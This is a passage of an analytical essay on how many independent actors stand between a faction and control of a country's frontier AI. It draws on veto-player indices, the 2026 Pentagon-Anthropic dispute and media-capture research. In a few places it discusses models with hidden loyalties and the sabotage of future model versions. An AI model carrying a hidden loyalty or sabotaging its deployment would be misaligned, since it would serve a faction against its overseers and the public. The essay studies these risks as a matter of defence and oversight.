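With *m* independent actors the variance would be *p*(1 − *p*)/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent actors that would spread the risk equally well:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Five actors with a correlation of 0.5 count as 1.7. Adding more actors soon stops helping, because *m* can never exceed 1/*r*:

| Actors | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.3 | *r* = 0.5 |
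|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| Any number | under 10 | under 3.3 | under 2 |

The correction also works for actors of different sizes, with a corrected index of HHI + *r* · (10,000 − HHI). For the five American developers, a correlation of 0.1 would raise the HHI from 2,219 to about 3,000 and lower the effective number from 4.5 to 3.3. With a correlation of 0.5, the effective number would be 1.6.

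The second correction models a common cause, an event that brings every actor under control at once. For example, a faction that held the government could use a law that lets the government compel any developer. Safety engineers use similar models for backup equipment, because one flood can disable both the main pump and the spare.

Suppose each of five developers has a 20 per cent chance of capture, and a tenth of that, 2 percentage points, comes from a common cause. If the common cause does not occur, each developer falls independently with a probability of 18.4 per cent, which keeps its total chance at 20 per cent. The probability that all five fall is then

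0.02 + 0.98 × 0.184⁵ ≈ 0.02

| Developers captured | All independent | A tenth of the risk shared |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 67% | 64% |
| At least three | 5.8% | 6.5% |
| All five | 0.03% | 2.0% |

If the developers share a tenth of the risk, a faction is about 60 times as likely to capture all five. Its chance of capturing at least three hardly changes, and its chance of capturing at least one falls slightly. Adding developers would not prevent total capture, because even with fifty, the common cause would still have a 2 per cent chance of bringing them all down.

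The two corrections can give very different impressions of the same danger. In the example with a common cause, the correlation between any two developers is only 0.08, so the first formula counts the five developers as 3.8 independent ones. The chance of losing 3.8 independent developers would be about 0.2 per cent, a ninth of the true chance of losing all five. Correlation describes the usual spread of outcomes and understates the chance of rare events in which every developer is lost. An analyst who worries about a faction taking most of a country's AI should therefore list the possible common causes and estimate each one separately, and use the correlation formula only for a rough overall count.

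### One government, several developers

The most obvious common cause for American developers is their government. In early December 2026, *The New York Times* reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography. The agency also reportedly wanted further work limited to a small team that would coordinate with it. Both companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and had told the government before the public.

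Anthropic and OpenAI together had 48 per cent of the five developers' computing power in December 2025, and the same agency made a request to both. This is evidence of joint exposure, but not of joint control. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), the companies announced no pause, though they said they had restricted access to the findings. The request was also not an order, and it concerned only one line of research.

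The small team comes closer than a pause to the danger of exclusive access, because a few people approved by one agency would know how to attack codes that everyone else still relied on. There may be good security reasons for such an arrangement, but a faction could then reach the secrets of two developers through one office, and the count of developers would stay the same.

One episode is not enough to estimate how strongly the developers' responses correlate. An analyst could start by recording every government request, which developers received it, and which complied, and would learn the most from the refusals.

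Developers could also be linked by a secret or tacit agreement with one another. In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting slower AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

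The four companies had 84 per cent of the five developers' computing power in December 2025. Counting them as one actor would raise the HHI to about 7,280, but even a proven agreement would not justify that, because it would bind the companies on the pace of development and leave each in charge of its own models. Public statements are weak evidence of an agreement, since people who see the same risk may independently call for the same response. Similar behaviour matters to the count only if it makes the developers come under a faction's control together, and each of the four companies could still resist a faction on its own even if they all slowed down together.

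## Counting those who can refuse

A developer can resist a faction by refusing to supply it with AI. This matters most if the faction already leads the government, because it can then try to buy the AI or order the developer to hand it over, rather than having to seize it. Political scientists use the term "veto player" for an actor whose agreement is necessary for a decision, and they have built several indices that count veto players.

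### Tsebelis's theory of veto players

George Tsebelis (1995) wanted to compare very different political systems by their capacity to change policy. In *Decision Making in Political Systems*, he defines veto players as individual or collective actors whose agreement is required to change the status quo. A president is an individual veto player, while a legislative chamber is a collective one that agrees by majority vote. Veto players can be institutions, such as presidents and chambers, or the parties in a governing coalition.

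Both the number of veto players and the distance between their preferences matter. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 (no AI surveillance of the public) to 10 (surveillance of everyone), current policy is at 1, the president's ideal is 8, and the legislature's is 4. Each prefers policies closer to its own ideal. The legislature will accept anything between 1 and 7, because 7 is as far from its ideal as current policy is. The president would accept anything in that range, so policy can move as far as 7. If the legislature's ideal were 2, policy could move only as far as 3.

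A second chamber whose ideal is 6 would accept every change that the other two accept, so adding it would make no difference. This is an example of what Tsebelis calls the absorption rule, which is that a new veto player has no effect if its preferences lie within the range of the others'. A second chamber at 2 would instead reduce the limit from 7 to 3, and one at 0 would block any increase.

Cohesion, or how closely the members of a collective player agree, matters when a decision involves several issues. A president can offer different packages to different majorities, so it is usually easier to win approval from a divided chamber than from a united one.

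Veto players protect the status quo, whatever it is. If a faction already has a frontier model without restrictions, veto players make it harder to impose restrictions later. In the introduction to *Veto Players*, Tsebelis (2002) says he is not trying to show which institutions are better.

To apply the theory, an analyst also needs to know what each actor wants. Its basic idea, according to Ganghof (2003), is that actors with a veto use it against policies that harm their interests. An analyst who counts vetoes without asking who would use them will overestimate the protection they provide.

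### Henisz's index of political constraints

Witold Henisz turned these ideas into a score between 0 and 1. He used it in *The Institutional Environment for Economic Growth* (2000) to study why some countries' economies grow faster than others. One version covers the executive and up to two legislative chambers. A broader version adds the judiciary and sub-federal governments, according to the Quality of Government Institute's *Political Constraints Index V*.

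Henisz assumes that the actors' ideal policies and the status quo are independent random points on a line of length 1, with every position equally likely. The score then follows in four steps:

1. With *n* veto players and the status quo, there are *n* + 1 points. On average they divide the line into *n* + 2 equal gaps.
2. The players can agree on a change only if the status quo is at one end of the row of points. Otherwise at least two of them want to move in opposite directions. The chance of this is 2/(*n* + 1).
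3. The nearest player is then one gap away and accepts anything up to two gaps from the status quo, a range of 2/(*n* + 2). Everyone else accepts that range too.
4. Multiplying the two gives the average room for change, and the score is what remains:

constraint = 1 − 4 / ((*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)), for *n* of 2 or more

An executive who needs nobody's consent scores 0 by definition. One additional independent veto player raises the score to 0.67, a second to 0.80 and a third to 0.87, so each adds less than the one before.

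Real branches of government are seldom independent, so Henisz adjusts the score for party control. The adjustment uses the chance *F* that two legislators picked at random belong to different parties, which is close to 1 − HHI/10,000 when HHI is calculated from the parties' shares of seats. For a country with one chamber, the score is 0.67 · *F* if the president's party controls the chamber and 0.67 · (1 − *F*) if the opposition does.

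Suppose one party has 80 per cent of the seats and another has 20, so *F* is 0.32. The score is 0.21 if the larger party is the president's and 0.45 if it is the opposition. Divisions help a friendly chamber constrain the president, because some of its members may rebel, but they make a hostile chamber less of a constraint, because the president can win some of its members over.

### The checks measure

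The World Bank's Database of Political Institutions has a simpler measure, called checks. *Measures of Political Risk* (2016) describes it as a count of veto players, adjusted for whether they are independent of one another, based on electoral competition, party affiliation and electoral rules. A country without an effective legislature gets the lowest score. Unlike in Henisz's index, each further veto player adds the same amount to the score.

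In a presidential system, a legislative chamber normally adds a point. It adds nothing if the president's party controls the lower house and voters choose between closed party lists, because legislators then owe their seats to party leaders. This reasoning is useful for AI because it also applies to any official who is supposed to check a president but whom the president can dismiss.

### Whose consent a government needs

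Neither index covers AI, but an analyst can use the same method for a single decision. Suppose a US president wants an agency to use a frontier model for mass surveillance of Americans. Several others may have to agree:

| Actor | Why its consent may be necessary | How the president could do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Congress | It grants money and legal powers | Rely on existing budgets and laws |
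| Courts | They issue warrants and can stop unlawful programmes | Act where no warrant is required, until somebody sues |
| Officials who test and approve software | Agencies need their approval to run a model | Replace or overrule them |
| Model developer | It supplies the model and sets contract terms | Use a rival's model, or compel the developer |
| Cloud provider or contractor | It runs the model on secure computers | Hire another one |

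The next step is to remove from the count anyone the president can replace or bypass. The absorption rule then removes anyone who wants what the president wants, or whose preferences fall between those of the president and another remaining veto player. This rule may remove a Congress controlled by the president's party, or a developer whose chief executive supports the programme.

How many vetoes remain depends on how the AI is used. A chamber might support a president on border control but refuse to let an agency monitor the opposition, so a single national score for AI vetoes would hide the cases that matter most. In the worst case, existing law permits the surveillance without a warrant, the money is available and one capable developer is willing. Nobody else then has to consent beforehand, even in a country with five frontier developers, though staff might still refuse to do the work.

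### More suppliers, fewer vetoes

Having several developers makes it harder for anyone to capture most of the country's AI, but it also makes each developer easier to replace, which can help a faction that leads the government.

Henisz's method can measure how constrained an executive is. An executive who needs the consent of one independent supplier scores 0.67, and one who needs the consent of two scores 0.80. If the consent of either of two suppliers is enough, the same reasoning gives only 0.53, because the executive can choose the one that allows more.

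A second calculation includes the use of force. Suppose each supplier has a 50 per cent chance of refusing, and the government has a 10 per cent chance of forcing a supplier that refuses. Both figures are invented, and the suppliers act independently. The government's chance of getting what it wants is:

| Suppliers | Any one of them will do | It needs all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 55% |
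| 2 | 80% | 30% |
| 3 | 91% | 17% |
| 5 | 98% | 5% |

A sole supplier has a real veto, but it is also the only company the faction has to capture. If the government had an 80 per cent chance of forcing it, the 55 per cent in the first row would rise to 90 per cent, about the same as with three interchangeable suppliers. Relying on one company's refusal makes sense only if that company is very hard to coerce.

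The right-hand column applies when suppliers do different jobs and none can take over another's. Refusals are also more effective when suppliers refuse together. If a shared standard led five interchangeable suppliers to make the same choice, still with a 50 per cent chance of refusing, the government's chance of success would fall from 98 to 70 per cent. That is still higher than the 55 per cent for a sole supplier, because the government could try to force each of the five.

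### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A dispute in 2026 tested how much difference one supplier's refusal makes. The fullest public account is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

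That autumn the department told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare, and that existing law had not anticipated what AI would make possible in surveillance. The wording mattered because, where the law has such a gap, a contract that permits every lawful use removes the supplier's veto and no other veto replaces it.

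On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. By Anthropic's undisputed account, Hegseth said the department had many other vendors, who "would never hold any veto power" over it. He gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from government work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

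The two threats suit opposite situations, since a government can safely exclude a supplier it can replace but has to compel one it can't. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the case in California, made the related legal point that the act would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security rather than as a danger to it.

Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving agencies such as the Defense Department six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, and on 3 March he formally designated it a supply chain risk.

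Replacing Claude took months but was possible. On 10 September Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, told reporters that about 90 per cent of classified work had moved to other companies' models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Maven, a military system built by the software company Palantir, had switched months earlier. Michael said its users liked newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the migration is good evidence that Anthropic was replaceable for most of this work.

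It is weaker evidence about the two uses that Anthropic refused. A company can replace Claude for analysing intelligence without agreeing to help with mass surveillance. But Hegseth had ordered in January that every contract for AI services include the "any lawful use" wording, so a new supplier that accepted it would have no contractual ground for refusing a lawful use.

Michael also said that the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on one model, regardless of the dispute with Anthropic. The reason he gave was that the leading model changes so often that a sole supplier might fall behind. Buying from several suppliers is ordinary good purchasing, and it leaves each of them with less power to refuse.

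### A veto that ends on delivery

According to the court record, once Hegseth's department has a copy of Claude, Anthropic cannot see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. The company's restrictions existed only in the contract, and it had no technical means of enforcing them. Anthropic therefore had much less control than Hegseth implied when he accused it of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations.

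Michael first told the court that Anthropic might switch off or change Claude during an operation. The government later dropped that argument and argued instead that a future version might be sabotaged. Michael also said that in a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders wanted the department to call them in real time for any exception to the two restrictions. That would have been close to a veto over individual operations, but Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought a role in operational decisions beyond its usage policies.

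Anthropic could therefore refuse to supply new models but could not take back a model it had already supplied. A supplier that runs the model on its own computers has more power, because it can stop the service at any time. Researchers who count vetoes should record where the model runs and whether the supplier must consent once or continuously.

Anthropic's position improved when it announced its Mythos model, only weeks after the ban. The company briefed officials at several agencies on the model. Amodei and senior White House officials had what Anthropic called productive talks about working together, and news reports said that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using Mythos. The government could do without Claude, but it wanted Mythos, which no other company could supply. This suggests that being the sole supplier gave Anthropic some bargaining power, although the stated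 purpose was cyberdefence, which Anthropic had never refused to support.

### What the courts have decided

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two different laws. The results so far conflict:

| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 8 April | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit | Refused to suspend the designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
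| 27 August | District court in California | Found the president's and Hegseth's measures illegal, including the designation under the other law |
| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | Upheld the exclusion of Claude by two votes to one |

In California, Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. Her ruling protects a company from punishment for refusing, but she noted that the department was free to choose its own AI supplier, so the ruling doesn't stop it from getting what it wants from another company.

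In Washington, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao held that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude in its systems as a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that both had suggested at the May hearing that unpredictable models and a lack of trust in the vendor might be reason enough. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

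Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive.

The outcome will affect suppliers other than Anthropic. The company argues that the ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Vincent (October 2026) reported in the news site DefenseScoop that seventeen former officials from both parties warned in a legal brief that it would "threaten all defense contractors".

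These arguments come from one side of a lawsuit, but the incentive is real. Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. If other developers expect the same treatment, each becomes less likely to refuse. In the invented example, lowering the chance of refusal from 50 to 20 per cent would raise the government's chance of success from 55 to 82 per cent with a single supplier, and make success almost certain with three interchangeable ones.

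### Would a federal regulator add a veto?

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious bills on frontier AI that members of Congress had put forward by early December 2026: the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from three House members; the MONITOR Act, introduced by Senator Adam Schiff; and a revised version of Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. MONITOR goes furthest on licensing, since developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model.

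All three would give the government a clear veto over developers. The government could use it to stop a company from releasing a model that would help a private faction. Evaluations might also expose a model's hidden loyalty before many institutions relied on it.

The power to license models may not give the regulator a veto over the executive. If a licence is necessary only for release, an agency could use an unreleased model under contract without one. Even if the law covered the government's own use, the regulator would belong to a department whose secretary the president appoints and can dismiss. Under the absorption rule, a regulator that wants what the president wants does not count as an additional veto. The checks measure supports the same conclusion, since it does not count legislators who owe their seats to the leaders they are supposed to check.

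Such a regulator could even help a faction that already controls the executive, by blocking developers that refuse to cooperate and approving those that agree. Commerce showed in its June letters to Anthropic that it can shut off a model and then choose who gets it back. Hashim and colleagues write that MONITOR would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. The effect depends heavily on the details of the law, because published criteria and a right of appeal would make selective approval harder than it is now.

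The regulator would count as a veto player against the president only if the law required its consent for government use of AI, protected its head from dismissal and let someone sue if an agency went ahead without that consent. The protection from dismissal would also have to survive a constitutional challenge. None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, so states could still restrict developers, but states generally cannot regulate what federal agencies do.

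Congress could also ban a use outright, such as AI-driven mass surveillance of Americans by any agency. An agency could not get around the ban by changing suppliers, and an "any lawful use" clause would no longer cover the practice. But the president could veto that law too, and Congress would then need two-thirds of the votes in each chamber to override the veto.

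## Firms as the unit: whether more of them make capture harder

Having interchangeable suppliers helps a government that needs only one of them, but a faction that needs to control every firm must win over each one. Economists have studied how governments try to do this with the news media, where "capture" means that a government gets nominally independent outlets to suppress news that would hurt it.

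### The price of silencing every outlet

In the standard model, from Besley and Prat (2005), in *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand?*, a politician in office faces an election. Voters can't tell whether the politician is good or bad. If the politician is bad, all *n* news outlets may obtain proof of it, and each can publish the proof or take a payment to stay silent. Three quantities decide what happens:

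- *r* is the value of re-election to the politician.
- *a* is what an outlet earns from its audience if it alone publishes. If *m* outlets publish, each earns *a*/*m*.
- *τ* (tau) is what it costs the politician to give an outlet one dollar's worth of benefit. If a new law is worth $1 million to a newspaper's owner and costs the politician $2 million in money, effort and reputation, *τ* is 2.

One published story informs every voter, so paying off only some of the outlets would be a waste of money. The politician therefore pays all of them or none. Suppose every outlet but one has agreed to stay silent. The last one would have the story to itself if it refused, so it won't accept less than *a*. Every outlet can reason this way, and each payment of *a* costs the politician *τa*. The total is

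cost of capture = *nτa*

The politician gives up once this cost reaches *r*, which happens when

*n* ≥ *r* / (*τa*)

For example, if *r* is $90 million, *a* is $10 million and *τ* is 2, then *r*/(*τa*) is 4.5. Silencing four outlets would cost $80 million, so the politician buys their silence. Silencing five would cost $100 million, which is more than *r*, so they stay independent. If all five published, each would earn only $2 million from the story, but each can demand $10 million for its silence. In the model, more outlets protect the public because of this gap.

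The number needed also depends on *τ*. At a *τ* of 1.2, the same politician could afford seven outlets. Besley and Prat expect *τ* to be lowest for most state-owned media, low for owners with other businesses that a government can favour, and highest for private outlets with many shareholders.

Besley and Prat's comparison of 88 countries fits their model. Where the five largest newspapers had more than 75 per cent of the market, heads of government had been in office for 10.8 years on average, compared with 5.3 years elsewhere, and corruption was worse. Besley and Prat warn against reading this as cause and effect. A leader who stays long enough may well concentrate the press.

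### When extra outlets lower the price

Competition can also make capture cheaper, as Trombetta and Rossignoli (2020), in *The Price of Silence*, show by changing two of the assumptions.

In their version, only some voters look for political news. The others choose an outlet for its sport or gossip and learn of the scandal only if that outlet publishes it. If fewer than half of voters look for political news, the politician can leave a few outlets free and still win. If 40 per cent do, silencing five-sixths of the outlets is enough.

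The other change is that profits rise more than proportionally with readership. In the main example, an outlet with twice the readers earns four times as much. This can happen when outlets earn money from advertising. Competition divides the readers among outlets, and an outlet with few readers then earns very little.

The table applies their formula with 40 per cent of voters looking for political news and *τ* equal to 1. Costs are in multiples of what a single outlet read by everyone would earn.

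| Outlets | Cost if one outlet informs everyone | Outlets to silence if 40% look for news | Cost with proportional profits | Cost if doubling readers quadruples profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 1.2 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 2.0 | 1.28 |
| 6 | 6 | 5 | 1.0 | 0.40 |
| 12 | 12 | 10 | 1.3 | 0.31 |
| 60 | 60 | 50 | 1.8 | 0.10 |

If re-election is worth 1 on this scale, the politician in the last column can capture a market with three or fewer outlets, or with six or more, but not one with four or five.

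The cost drops between five and six outlets because with six the politician can leave one free. An outlet that refuses a bribe then has to share the interested readers with the free one, so refusing pays less. With proportional profits, this keeps the cost from exceeding 2, however many outlets there are. The cost falls towards zero only if the assumption about profits holds and most voters don't look for political news. If most did, the politician would have to silence every outlet, and the cost would eventually grow without limit as outlets were added, even under the assumption about profits.

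The evidence is mixed on whether more firms make capture harder. Trombetta and Rossignoli cite Julia Cagé's finding that a new French local newspaper cut its rivals' circulation by nearly 20 per cent, and an Italian study that found new local papers raised the incumbent's chances of re-election. They also cite a review by Ruben Enikolopov and Maria Petrova, who found that competition helps reduce capture, although most tests for capture are indirect.

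### What Montesinos paid in Peru

For Peru in the late 1990s there are receipts. Vladimiro Montesinos, who ran the secret police under President Alberto Fujimori, bribed politicians, judges and media owners. He made them sign for the money and filmed many of the meetings. McMillan and Zoido (2004), in *How to Subvert Democracy*, used these records to compare prices:

| Whom Montesinos bribed | Usual monthly bribe | Monthly total | How many he needed |
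|---|---|---|---|
| Television owners | $500,000 to $1.5 million for the three largest payments | Over $3 million | Every widely watched channel |
| Politicians | $5,000 to $20,000 | Under $300,000 | Ten more votes in Congress |
| Judges | $5,000 to $10,000 in the higher courts | About $250,000, a guess from incomplete data | Three of five on the Supreme Court |

Fujimori's party had won 51 of the 120 seats in Congress. Of the 69 opposition members, Montesinos bribed twelve to join the party and five more to act as informants. If one asked for too much, he could try another. A television owner had much more bargaining power, because a single popular channel outside the deal could expose everything. McMillan and Zoido see the larger bribes paid to television owners as evidence of this power, as Besley and Prat's model would predict.

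Bargaining power probably doesn't explain the whole difference in bribes. Television owners were richer than judges, so a few thousand dollars a month might not have swayed them. Television could also turn the whole public against the government, so Montesinos had more at stake there. But the channels were heavily in debt, which may have led their owners to accept smaller bribes.

Montesinos could also coerce owners instead of paying them. Baruch Ivcher, the majority owner of Channel 2, later told a reporter that he had turned down $19 million for a government veto over his news programmes. After the channel reported on Montesinos's income, the government took away Ivcher's citizenship, which made it illegal for him to own a television channel, and a friendly judge gave control to minority shareholders. Coercion had drawbacks too, since the affair led to protests in Lima and a condemnation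 from the US House of Representatives.

By 2000 Montesinos controlled the state channel, all five private broadcasters and one of two cable news channels. The other, Channel N, had only tens of thousands of viewers. He may have thought it harmless, or he may have been unable to buy it because it belonged to *El Comercio*, a financially sound newspaper whose owners valued its reputation. In September 2000 an opposition congressman released a tape of Montesinos bribing a politician. Channel N showed it repeatedly, and its few viewers could tell others about it. The bribed channels then broadcast the tape too, despite Montesinos's threats, and the government collapsed.

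### More owners, same patron

Later research has measured capture through legal favours. Szeidl and Szucs (2017), in *Media Capture through Favor Exchange*, compared how state-owned and private companies in Hungary spent their advertising money. In 2011 the free newspaper *Metropol* was bought by a business partner of Lajos Simicska, who had once been Prime Minister Viktor Orbán's roommate. Within a month, state-owned companies raised *Metropol*'s share of their newspaper advertising from 20 to 50 per cent. Private companies did not do the same, so a sudden change in readership probably does not explain the increase.

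Simicska and Orbán fell out in February 2015. State-owned companies cut his two dailies' share of their newspaper advertising from 60 to 20 per cent. Before the break, Simicska's main political daily covered corruption slightly less than another pro-government paper did. Afterwards, it gave corruption about 70 per cent more space than that paper.

The government then favoured several investors with no close business ties to one another. When one of them bought the news site *Origo* in 2016, state advertising there rose sharply and its coverage of corruption fell. Szeidl and Szucs compare the new arrangement to divide and rule. A count of friendly owners would have risen during these years, even though their outlets had not become more independent.

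The published version, *Media Capture through Favor Exchange* (2021), concludes that owners' political views mattered as well as the exchange of favours. It also finds that state advertising makes owning media more profitable for the government's friends. A government can therefore change who owns the media, whereas Besley and Prat take the owners as given. A separate study of three Hungarian governments, summarised in Statewatch's *State advertising as an instrument of transformation of the media market*, also describes state advertising as a powerful tool of political favouritism.

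In their 2017 draft, Szeidl and Szucs also estimated *τ*, finding that it cost the Hungarian state about $1.90 to move a dollar to a friendly outlet because the advertising was poorly placed for its official purpose. They cite a lower cost, between $1.17 and $1.21, for favouritism in South Korean government procurement.

Having many firms can do little to prevent capture when they all depend on one customer, as in Turkey. Dragomir (2026), in *The Architecture of Media Capture*, writes that media owners there also have large construction, energy and telecommunications businesses that get most of their revenue from government contracts. Reporters Without Borders found that seven of the ten most important television owners had ties to the ruling party. Turkey still has many outlets, but they report much the same things.

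Permits can work like contracts. In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission had to approve the sale of Paramount, which owns the broadcaster CBS, to the film company Skydance. According to Dragomir, the commission's chairman revived a complaint about a CBS interview, Paramount paid $16 million to settle with President Trump, and the commission approved the sale after Skydance's chief executive promised unbiased journalism. These events don't prove that the government changed what CBS reported. But approving a merger costs a government almost nothing and can be worth a great deal to the owner, so *τ* may be close to zero.

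### Why an AI firm is a weaker holdout than a television channel

One independent television channel could undo the purchase of all the others because news is easy to copy, whereas computing power is not. If a faction had captured every large American developer except SpaceXAI in December 2025, SpaceXAI would have had 10 per cent of the five developers' computing power. It could have shared this computing power with the faction's opponents, but sharing would not have increased the total.

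This also changes the bargaining, because a faction that needs only part of the total can do without some firms, and those firms can't demand special terms. The table uses Epoch AI's median estimates to show how many of the five developers it takes to supply a given share of their combined computing power, and how many would have to refuse before the rest could no longer supply it.

| Share the faction needs | Fewest developers that can supply it | Fewest developers that can block it |
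|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 5 |
| 25% | 1 | 4 |
| 50% | 2 | 2 |
| 75% | 4 | 1 |

If the faction needs half, no single developer can stop it, and the only pair that can is OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Most developers are then in the same position as Peru's congressmen, because the faction can go to someone else. If it needs three-quarters, either OpenAI or DeepMind could block it alone and could demand a price like a television owner's.

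When firms are replaceable, having more of them makes capture cheaper if the faction needs only one and more expensive if it needs most of them. Suppose, using invented figures, that each firm would cooperate for some sum between nothing and $100 million, with every sum equally likely, and that the faction knows each firm's price. The cheapest of *n* firms then costs $100 million/(*n* + 1) on average, which is $50 million with one firm and $17 million with five. Buying the three cheapest of five would cost an average of $100 million, and buying all five would cost $250 million.

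Besley and Prat's result also depends on refusal becoming more profitable as other news outlets give in, with the last honest newspaper getting all the readers. An AI firm that refuses a government may lose business to rivals that agree, as Anthropic lost most of its classified work in 2026. Some private customers may prefer a firm that has refused, but probably too few to make up for the lost government business if the firm depends heavily on it.

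### Contracts, permits and threats

AI firms depend on governments for contracts, data centre permits, merger approvals and sometimes licences to serve foreign customers. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX also have large businesses outside AI that officials can help or harm. By Besley and Prat's reasoning, this makes them easier to influence than a firm that sells only AI.

If favours to AI firms take the form of contracts, the Korean procurement estimate may be a better guide to *τ* than the Hungarian advertising estimate. Lowering *τ* from 1.9 to 1.2 would raise the number of firms needed for protection by more than half, even in a market where every firm's refusal counted. The cost could be lower still if the government was going to buy AI anyway, because it would give up only the difference between the best supplier and the favoured one.

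Besley and Prat's basic model has payments but no threats. Suppose that refusing would cost each firm an amount *L* in lost contracts and permits. A firm then accepts any benefit above *a* − *L*, and capture costs

*nτ*(*a* − *L*)

as long as *L* is smaller than *a*. Once the threatened loss is as large as the gain from refusing, the price is zero for five firms and also for fifty.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests that threats can be larger than rewards. The company estimated that the measures against it could cost many times what its agreement with the department was worth, but it refused anyway. Owners and staff may value independence for its own sake, as *El Comercio*'s owners did, and a calculation based on profit would leave this out.

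Private revenue, by contrast, makes capture harder. In Besley and Prat's model, an outlet with a larger potential audience is harder to buy. An AI developer with many business and foreign customers would similarly have much to lose if those customers learned that a faction controlled it. Capture could therefore be much harder in a country whose five developers sell mainly to the public than in one whose five developers sell mainly to the state.

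Capture is also likely to be worth more than in the media model, where *r* is the value of one more term in office. A faction that expected to keep power for good would be willing to pay far more. In the example with a *τ* of 2 and an *a* of $10 million, raising *r* from $90 million to $9 billion raises the number of outlets needed from five to 450. No country will have that many frontier developers. The faction could also offer a share of its future power instead of money, although its partners would have reason to doubt its promise.

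### What a count of firms can predict

A count of firms is most useful when exposure alone would defeat the faction. A developer the faction hasn't captured could then do what Channel N did, for example by showing that a rival's model has a hidden loyalty. But Besley and Prat assume that all outlets hold the same proof, and a developer normally can't inspect a rival's training or unreleased models. In one extension of their model, outlets choose how much to spend on reporting. Only the best-equipped outlets uncover the hardest stories, and the politician buys those outlets. If only developers near the frontier can detect a well-hidden loyalty, the count should include only developers with that ability and access to the suspect model, because twenty smaller firms would add little protection.

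If the faction needs a large share of computing power, the number of firms gives only a rough idea of how many it must win over. The number of firms that could block it by refusing is more informative, and depends on the firms' sizes and the share needed. If one capable model is enough, having more firms makes capture easier because the faction has more potential targets.

In none of these cases can an analyst predict how hard the firms are to capture from their number alone. The analyst would also need to know how much of each firm's revenue comes from the government, which permits it is waiting for, and how much business it would gain or lose by refusing the government. A count of Turkey's television owners would have suggested a healthy number of independent firms, even though their main customer was the government.

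These models also assume that the faction is in government and has to win over the firms from outside. If a chief executive joins the faction, the firm may follow without being paid, and the number of firms would be the same either way.

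## Agencies as the unit: evidence from divided security forces

A faction inside a government has to take account of the other parts of that government, especially the armed ones. Rulers have long divided their soldiers and police among rival organisations so that no single one can overthrow them, a practice political scientists call counterbalancing. A ruler sets up a presidential guard, a militarised police force or a militia beside the regular army, and hopes it will fight if the army attempts a coup. Saddam Hussein had several such forces in Iraq, including the Republican Guard and the Fedayeen Saddam. The political scientist Erica De Bruin writes in Good Authority's *Trump wants Venezuela’s military to remove its president* that India's early leaders also invested in internal security forces to protect the government.

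Agencies with their own AI might check one another in the same way. Nobody has data on that, but research on coups can show whether dividing armed force protects a government, and why.

### Two ways to count armed forces

Ulrich Pilster and Tobias Böhmelt measure how evenly a country divides its troops. They list every organisation able to fight on the ground, including paramilitary ones, and add up the regular soldiers and active reserves in each. They then calculate the effective number of organisations with the formula Laakso and Taagepera used for political parties. Böhmelt, Ruggeri and Pilster describe such data for 198 states from 1970 to 2014 in *Counterbalancing, Spatial Dependence, and Peer-Group Effects*.

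De Bruin pays more attention to what each force can do. Her State Security Forces data (De Bruin 2021) cover 375 forces in 110 countries from 1960 to 2010 and record how each force is commanded, staffed, equipped and deployed. She explains in Hamilton College's *De Bruin Book Addresses Hot Topic* that to act as a counterweight, a force must report to the regime outside the military chain of command. It also needs access to the places that plotters would try to seize.

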